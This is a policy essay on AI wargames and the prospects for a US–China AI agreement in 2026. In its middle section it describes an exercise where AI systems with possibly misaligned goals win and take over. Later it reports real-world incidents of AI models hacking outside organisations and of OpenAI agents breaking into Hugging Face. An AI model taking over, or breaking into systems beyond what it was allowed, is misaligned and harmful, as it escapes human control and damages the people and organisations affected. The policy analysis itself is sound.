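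Each turn represents about two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, such as recruiting foreign researchers or blockading a port, and decides what AI research to fund. It can keep either choice secret. All the teams commit before they learn the others' choices, and the facilitator then works out the consequences, sometimes with dice. The most advanced technology in the game is roughly equivalent to AGI.

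The companies nearly always raced when their research was public. They usually sided with their own governments, so the later turns became a contest between American and Chinese blocs. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. The governments often tried to negotiate near the end, but they were short of time and usually failed to agree on terms.

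Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games. The facilitator could then ask each team in secret whether it would comply or try to cheat. Cheating was easier if the players had put little work into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. This lends some support to "The Corked Bottle", since players facing a similar choice often did what RAND had imagined, but it is equally consistent with a story in which only one side cheats.

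In almost all of the 43 games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait. No team waited because of an immediate safety concern. Yet in at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to know and care a lot about AI risk.

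In "Two Moonshots", by contrast, players who emphasised safety leaned towards an entente. The difference is probably due in large part to the players' roles. RAND's players advise a president, and nobody keeps score. In Intelligence Rising, teams have victory conditions and face rivals who may be cheating. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, so a team that holds back may feel that it is playing badly. The secret question about cheating may also encourage it by reminding each team that it can cheat. Real governments presumably need no reminder, but they may fear the consequences more than players do.

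The racing in Intelligence Rising is still plausible, because a company's chief executive also has rivals and something to win. But people who are concerned about AI when they sit on an advisory committee, even those who know the subject well, may lose that concern when they join a competing team. This is a reason to doubt that leaders will cooperate just because they have come to understand the danger.

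Running the exercises made the facilitators more afraid of war over AI. In their experience, the losing side often attacked because it expected the winner to dominate it forever. They concluded that the United States and China need an agreement that each will leave the other's system of government alone, whichever wins the AI race. Though strongly committed to Western values, they became more willing to accept a Chinese victory under such an agreement.

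This agreement would limit how the winner uses AI but, unlike a pause, not what anyone builds. It could reduce the incentive to race even if neither side slowed down, because coming second would be less terrible. But the winner might break its promise once nobody could stop it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest building safeguards into the AI systems and letting the other side oversee the work. They recognise this would require unprecedented cooperation on each country's most sensitive technology, so the agreement would still need inspectors.

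These results are dated, since the games ended in July 2024 and the analysis leaves out those that used a "policy tree", a feature the designers added in 2023 to reflect newer research on governing AI. Players with better policy options might have cooperated more. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (March 2025) brought the findings to a wider audience but drew on the same 43 games.

### When only one power is cautious

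The AI Futures Project runs exercises in which one player controls the AI systems, whose goals may or may not match what humans want. One participant has described two of these games, but a single person's account is useful mainly for the questions it raises.

In the first game, which resembled Plan A, the American government was more competent and more afraid of AI than the participant expects a real one to be. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second game, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the competent and frightened one, and it found both an AI takeover and American dominance unacceptable. The other human players behaved much as they expected their real counterparts to. China failed to bring about a pause, and the AIs won easily.

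The participant attributes the outcomes to the two countries' very different alternatives to a deal. The United States had more computing power and influence, so without an agreement it could expect to win the race, at some risk of losing control of AI. China could expect to lose, so in the first game it was willing to accept almost any American offer that gave it a share of the benefits. It made a counterproposal, but even trading partners such as Brazil would not support China because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second game, China was the one seeking a pause, and it had little the Americans wanted.

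Suppose, for illustration, that the United States values the race at 60, China values it at 20, and a joint pause would be worth 100 in total. If they split that equally, each gets 50, so China gains 30 by agreeing and the United States loses 10. If the United States came to fear AI more and valued the race at only 40, it would gain 10 by agreeing to the same split. If only China became more fearful, the United States would still lose 10.

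But with the same numbers, China could offer the United States 65 and keep 35, and both would do better than in a race. So China may have had more to offer than the participant thought, provided the Americans believed the pause would hold. One of the people who run the games also thought China could have played more boldly, and would like to run the game again with China pressing for a deal early. The game left little time for that, because it began only about nine months before superintelligence.

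In the second game, missiles destroyed data centres containing much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan's chip factories more important. If the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds three a month, a month's production is 3% of the total. After a strike destroys 70 units, it is 10% of the remaining 30. Such a strike would complicate any agreement, because inspectors who had focused on data centres would need to turn quickly to the factories.

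Comparing the two games is useful because the cautious power differs while much else stays the same. But the designers made the American government in the first game want a pause, so the easy victory is weak evidence of whether a real American government would do the same. With only one game of each kind, the difference could also come from who happened to be playing.

### Designing an exercise about cooperation

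Most of these exercises begin with a race or a disaster already under way, which suits a crisis rehearsal but leaves little room for diplomacy. In "Two Moonshots", the script gives China a crash programme but no proposal for talks, so players who wanted an entente had to think of one themselves and imagine how Beijing would respond. More of them might have supported a specific Chinese offer, though the details might also have put them off.

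The way players were chosen is another weakness. RAND first drew players from offices that deal with AI or national security, then added people who had shown an interest in AI and others its own experts recommended. Intelligence Rising found its groups largely by word of mouth. Its 35 in-person games took place in Europe, the United States and Singapore, and the other eight were online. The facilitators report that players usually had China act at least as carefully on safety as the United States, which is better evidence of how these players see China than of how China would behave.

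The records are also sparse. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising completed a report form after only 17 of their 43 games. The form records how strongly several themes featured in a game, including agreements between states or companies, so they could at least publish the figures for those 17. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper, and they warn that this may have biased their conclusions. Smith and colleagues often specify whether an idea came up in two runs or in all four, which is more informative but does not show how many players in each run agreed with it.

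The largest gap is the lack of a comparison group. A suitable format already exists. In what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call an "alternative conditions" game, researchers change one part of the situation and see whether people decide differently. RAND plans something similar for "Robot Insurgency", where future players may be able to trace the cyberattack quickly. RAND could vary an offer from China in the same way.

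RAND could run "Two Moonshots" 24 times. In 12 randomly chosen sessions, the second briefing would include a Chinese proposal that both countries cap the size of training runs and admit inspectors. The other 12 would use the existing script. Each player would write down a recommendation before and after the discussion, so that researchers could separate the effect of the offer from that of persuasive colleagues. A questionnaire beforehand would show who feared China most and who feared AI most.

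The number of sessions matters because players in the same room influence one another. If nine of the 12 groups with the offer recommended an agreement and three of the 12 without it did, luck alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. Six runs, as in the "Two Moonshots" report, would be too few. Even if all three groups with the offer recommended an agreement and none of the three without it did, luck alone would produce a split that complete 10% of the time.

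Further sessions could vary how quickly players expect inspections to discover cheating, with some expecting it within two months and others only after a year. If players pay attention to the incentives in the game models, faster inspections should win more support. Designers could also start some games three years before AGI instead of a few months. A separate team should play China, preferably with advice from people who have negotiated with its government. The team could then refuse the American terms, or accept them and cheat.

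Players would still risk nothing by signing, whereas a president would have to consider Congress and an election. But the players' written reasons would be valuable. If most groups turned down the Chinese offer because they doubted the inspections, the next scenario set could include a future with better inspections to test whether officials still said no.

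## Whether cooperation is plausible enough to include

Planners who leave a US–China agreement out of a scenario set because it is unlikely are judging both how likely the two countries are to cooperate and how likely a future must be to justify an afternoon of officials' time. Most of the argument is about the chance of cooperation, even though what goes into the set depends on how likely a future has to be.

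The threshold for including cooperation should be low, and the two governments had already met it by late 2026 with regular talks and a plan for an emergency channel. A verified limit on AI development remains unlikely, but most scenario sets should still include a branch for it.

### How likely a future has to be

Thomas Schelling's remark about confusing the unfamiliar with the improbable, which RAND quotes, comes from his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), a history of why American officials failed to foresee the Japanese attack of 1941. Schelling argued that planners reason in a circle. An event they have not thought seriously about looks strange to them, so they assume it is improbable and see no need to think seriously about it. He believed that American officials had concentrated on a few obvious Japanese moves and neglected to hedge against the one Japan made.

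Most defence officials would find Chinese inspectors in an American data centre strange, and could easily leave them out of a scenario set for that reason. Schelling warned against confusing the unfamiliar with the improbable, but plenty of unfamiliar events are also improbable. Some people who know the idea of an AI treaty well still leave one out of their scenarios or doubt that one will happen. Cass-Beggs and da Mota had worked on proposals for international AI institutions before they wrote five stories without a treaty, and some of the doubters study China's technology professionally.

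A stronger argument for including cooperation is that RAND selects scenarios by impact. A set that includes a coup by AI systems cannot consistently exclude a working treaty just because the treaty is improbable. Excluding it would require arguing that the treaty would have too little impact, which is hard to believe of an agreement that could prevent several of the other scenarios.

Impact cannot be the only test, because anyone can invent a high-impact event, such as an asteroid hitting Taiwan's chip factories. Planners have limited time, so each scenario they add takes attention from another. It is therefore useful to compare a new scenario with the weakest one already in the set.

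Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set has two stories about war and room for one more scenario. A third war story has a 10% chance of coming true, but if officials have already rehearsed the first two, rehearsing it would prevent only 5 units of harm, so its expected benefit is 0.5. A working agreement has a 4% chance, but rehearsing it would prevent 20 units, because unprepared officials might miss the first signs of a covert project or wreck the agreement over a false alarm. Its expected benefit is 0.8, so it is the better choice even though it is less than half as likely. If its chance were below 2.5%, the third war story would be better.

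Somebody has to think about an agreement before it looks likely, because training inspectors and tracing chips take years. A planner could object that officials can wait to rehearse a treaty until negotiations begin, since a treaty gives years of warning while a war may give none. Waiting works for slow diplomacy like the missile talks of the 1980s, but it works badly for an agreement that leaders reach in a crisis, like the truce in "Multipolar world".

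A detailed story is always less likely than the general kind of future it illustrates. If a story depends on five independent details, each with an even chance, it has about a 3% chance of happening exactly as written. This applies to "Cold War 2" as much as to "Licensed utopia". It is therefore a mistake to dismiss one treaty story as far-fetched because continued rivalry is more likely, since that compares a single story with a whole class of futures.

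A cooperative future can reasonably be considered plausible enough to include if scenario writers can describe a route to it from the present, with each government acting for reasons it could really have, and if officials would learn more from rehearsing it than from the weakest scenario it might replace. The writers do not have to expect this future, but they need to know what the two governments want, and the record of 2026 is a good source for that.

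### Reasons to expect little

On 8 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks, rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), points out that his reasoning depends on what China does. His remark fits the coordination game in RAND's model if Chinese cooperation could change the American position, and the prisoner's dilemma if it would make no difference.

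In November, Bessent gave a reason for racing that does not depend on China refusing to cooperate. After a summit in Shenzhen, he told CNBC that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese promise to stop training new models would leave the existing ones in use, so this concern would be harder to resolve by treaty.

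Trump has gone further, opposing "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his administration's name for AI in general, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A mutual pause would do that. He also said in Shenzhen that "we have to watch it", which leaves room for a hotline. His term ends in January 2029, so his opposition is strong evidence against a treaty in 2027 but much weaker evidence about 2033. How much it counts therefore depends on the period a scenario set covers.

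Disputes over chips may outlast any one president. On 16 November, three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips in other countries' data centres, and two Chinese ministries objected. The American trade representative had already said that chip export controls were not on the agenda for September's talks, according to 虎嗅网's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site. Leaving them out probably made the talks easier. But MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A both begin by locating the chips, and governments will struggle to discuss that if they will not discuss who may buy chips.

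Two American analysts also expect little cooperation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the US-China relationship can support, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Both judgements are informed, but neither includes a probability or a date, so they cannot be compared with a threshold like the 2.5% in the example.

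McGuire's reason is that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In Plan A, China signs because it is behind and expects to lose. The two views are compatible if the size of the gap matters, since a government that still hopes to win has little reason to accept a tie. A scenario set could test this by setting its agreement in a future where the American lead has grown. Chan argues that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve talks.

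### What changed in 2026

The best evidence that people in the AI industry support restraint is "Pacing the Frontier", a letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies in the summer of 2026. They asked the US government to back international efforts to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems help build their successors. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. Anthropic said the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace, and OpenAI's chief scientist also supported coordination to slow development when necessary.

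The letter did not say what pacing would involve, and the two companies did not formally pause. They had stopped some training after discovering that their models had hacked outside organisations, but had largely resumed it by September. The endorsements suggest that at least some companies might accept a treaty that also bound their competitors. They are much weaker evidence about the Chinese companies, and no evidence about whether either government would sign.

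There is also some support in Congress, where Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay in which Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, warned against handing society over to AI. A treaty would need the support of two-thirds of senators, far more than one representative, but a scenario writer could plausibly give her position to a future president.

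Diplomacy moved faster than legislation. The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and create a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the terms each government published. They are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and China's State Council calls it AI.

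Two days before the September talks, CNN reported that American special-operations analysts had used an AI chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship, and that the resulting report wrongly concluded it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst rejected the report and the military called off the boarding. In the commentary on 虎嗅网, Wang Zhiyuan infers from the dates that the incident helped produce the channel. The dates are weak evidence for this, because neither government has made that connection and Trump and Xi had already discussed an AI channel in May. The incident is still a better argument for a hotline than most invented ones, because it required neither superintelligence nor malice.

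November's results were mixed. Bessent had expected the two sides to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The next formal round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. AsiaOne's report on the summit was published on 21 November, so it cannot confirm whether that round took place or what it produced.

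These events are also a small test of a common plot, used in "The Corked Bottle" and "Diplomacy", in which an AI accident frightens governments into an agreement. After real accidents in 2026, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, governments responded with talks and a planned hotline. That resembles the early part of "Diplomacy", before the deal to limit releases, but it does not show that a limit will follow. A writer who goes straight from a modest accident to a treaty now needs to explain why one would lead to the other.

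### From a hotline to a verified limit

A hotline lets governments tell each other about a problem without requiring them to develop less AI or let anyone see what they are developing. Even a hotline needs a good deal of work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two sides would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

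Suppose an American company's AI agent gets into a Chinese hospital's network and shuts it down. If Washington says nothing, Beijing may treat the failure as an attack. If Washington calls Beijing on a hotline, it has to admit that an American company lost control of its system, and Beijing may ask for technical records that reveal how the agent works. Washington would be more likely to call if the hotline protected such information. Beijing also has to believe the explanation, so the hotline needs some form of verification.

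The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Schelling was among those who had proposed one. The two countries reached a missile agreement nine years later, in 1972. A hotline can therefore come before arms control, but it could not have shown whether each side was complying with the agreement, which they could check by satellite. A hotline also works only if both sides are willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

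The Shenzhen understanding goes further than a hotline because it concerns what armed forces may do. By Bessent's account, it extends the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons to major military operations. But VOA notes that no written statement from the summit includes it. According to the Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (volny.centrum.cz), China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, and mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

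Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They also haven't settled what compliance means. A commander might approve every strike individually, or approve an operation once and let an AI choose 300 targets. In either case, a government could claim that a human was involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on the AI's recommendations. He also says there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and that governments should do this "homework" before a disaster.

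Scenario writers should therefore treat these forms of cooperation differently. Talks and a planned incident channel now belong in the starting conditions of any set about the United States and China, just as chip restrictions do. A set published in 2027 that left out the talks and the channel would need to explain how they collapsed. Unverified promises about military AI also exist already, and they make a good subject for a branch because they could fail in many ways. But the governments have published nothing to suggest they are negotiating verified limits on training, so a writer who includes such limits has to work out the steps that lead to them.

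### What each side might ask for

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, suggested some of those steps before the September talks. It argued that both countries had selfish reasons to prevent a loss of control, so they did not need to trust each other. The Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in power, and an AI that caused widespread chaos could threaten its rule. The institute thinks Chinese leaders are probably more afraid of a rushed American model than of anything their own companies might release. If so, they have good reason to want to know how American companies keep their systems under control.

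It proposed five results for the talks. The governments achieved one in full, at least on paper, and parts of others.

| Proposal | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Set up an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | Both governments agreed in September to create an incident channel. |
| Define a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing development | The September terms contain no definition. |
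| Start a working group on pacing and announce its next meeting | The governments arranged another dialogue, but on AI's risks and benefits in general. |
| Declare that research on alignment and control should be public | The September terms contain no such declaration, although Bessent expected an exchange of testing methods. |
| Issue a joint presidential statement on loss of control and pacing | Each side described an understanding on human control in its own words. |

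One would expect this pattern if governments find it easier to agree on communication than on restraint. The second proposal matters most for a later treaty, because without a definition neither side could say when a duty to slow down had begun.

The fourth proposal is unusual because it might be worth carrying out even if the other side cheats. If the United States published its research on controlling AI and China kept its own secret, American research could still make Chinese models safer, which would benefit Americans. This kind of cooperation is therefore harder to exploit than a limit on training. The Center for American Progress perhaps understates the difficulty when it claims that such research gives no lasting competitive advantage. Training models on human feedback began largely as a safety technique, but it also helped turn language models into successful products. The governments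 would have to decide which research makes a rival's AI safer without making it much more powerful.

Around the start of September, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published a post that many observers took as China's conditions for the talks. The first was to distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition. The second was that the United States should prove its rules bind its own companies by investigating them, disclosing how they identify risks and subjecting them to outside audits. The Center for American Progress argues that the second condition is mostly met, since U.S. states are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require audits from 2028. That seems generous, because the federal system for approving new models is secret, by the center's own account, and audits that begin in 2028 do little to meet a demand made in 2026.

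China also wants the United Nations to be the main place for governing AI. At a press conference on 28 September, a foreign journalist suggested that the new bilateral dialogue followed the narrower American approach and asked if China was changing its position. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated China's support for the UN and said Beijing was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) by 俄罗斯卫星通讯社, the Chinese service of the Russian agency Sputnik. Wang's commentary adds that China insists on reciprocity and does not want the United States alone to decide what counts as a serious threat.

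These terms are more useful to someone designing a scenario or an exercise than a general assumption that China will accept or refuse. They could form the Chinese offer that is missing from RAND's "Two Moonshots". Beijing might propose a shared definition of a dangerous capability, joint tests for it and equal audits of companies in both countries, with the results going to a UN body. American players would then have to decide what they objected to. Some might accept the tests but refuse to let Chinese auditors into a company that works for the Pentagon.

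RAND's own researchers have begun to describe the purpose of such an agreement. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that people can gain the benefits of AI only if humans can live alongside it while keeping meaningful control over their lives, and if the competing powers have security arrangements stable enough to make that possible. These conditions depend on each other, because governments at war would have little time to protect human control, and people who had lost control of AI could not keep the peace between its owners.

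Yuan (2026), a research assistant at Fudan University in Shanghai, reads this argument optimistically. Introducing a Chinese translation of *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Yuan finds "a limited but meaningful basis for cooperation" in the paper and highlights a line about both countries' shared interest in avoiding futures that would end their capacity for self-determination. Yuan then presents the paper as a plan for coordinated action towards a shared future for humanity, which echoes a slogan of Chinese diplomacy. In their summary, Predd and colleagues are more cautious and call only for enough stability among competitors. Yuan's introduction shows that someone at a Chinese university can find common ground in an American security paper, but the translation carries a disclaimer and is not a statement of Chinese policy.

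The shared interest is still a helpful starting point for a story because it does not require either government to stop competing. A treaty based on that interest could allow one country to become somewhat richer or stronger, as long as both kept control of their own futures.

Planners who include such a treaty could also list signposts, as RAND does for its assumptions, and revise their estimate as events unfold. A shared definition of an incident would be a modest signpost. A written version of the Shenzhen understanding would be a stronger one, especially if it explained what human involvement meant. The strongest would be an agreement to exchange lists of large data centres and the chips in them, since neither government needs that information to run a hotline.
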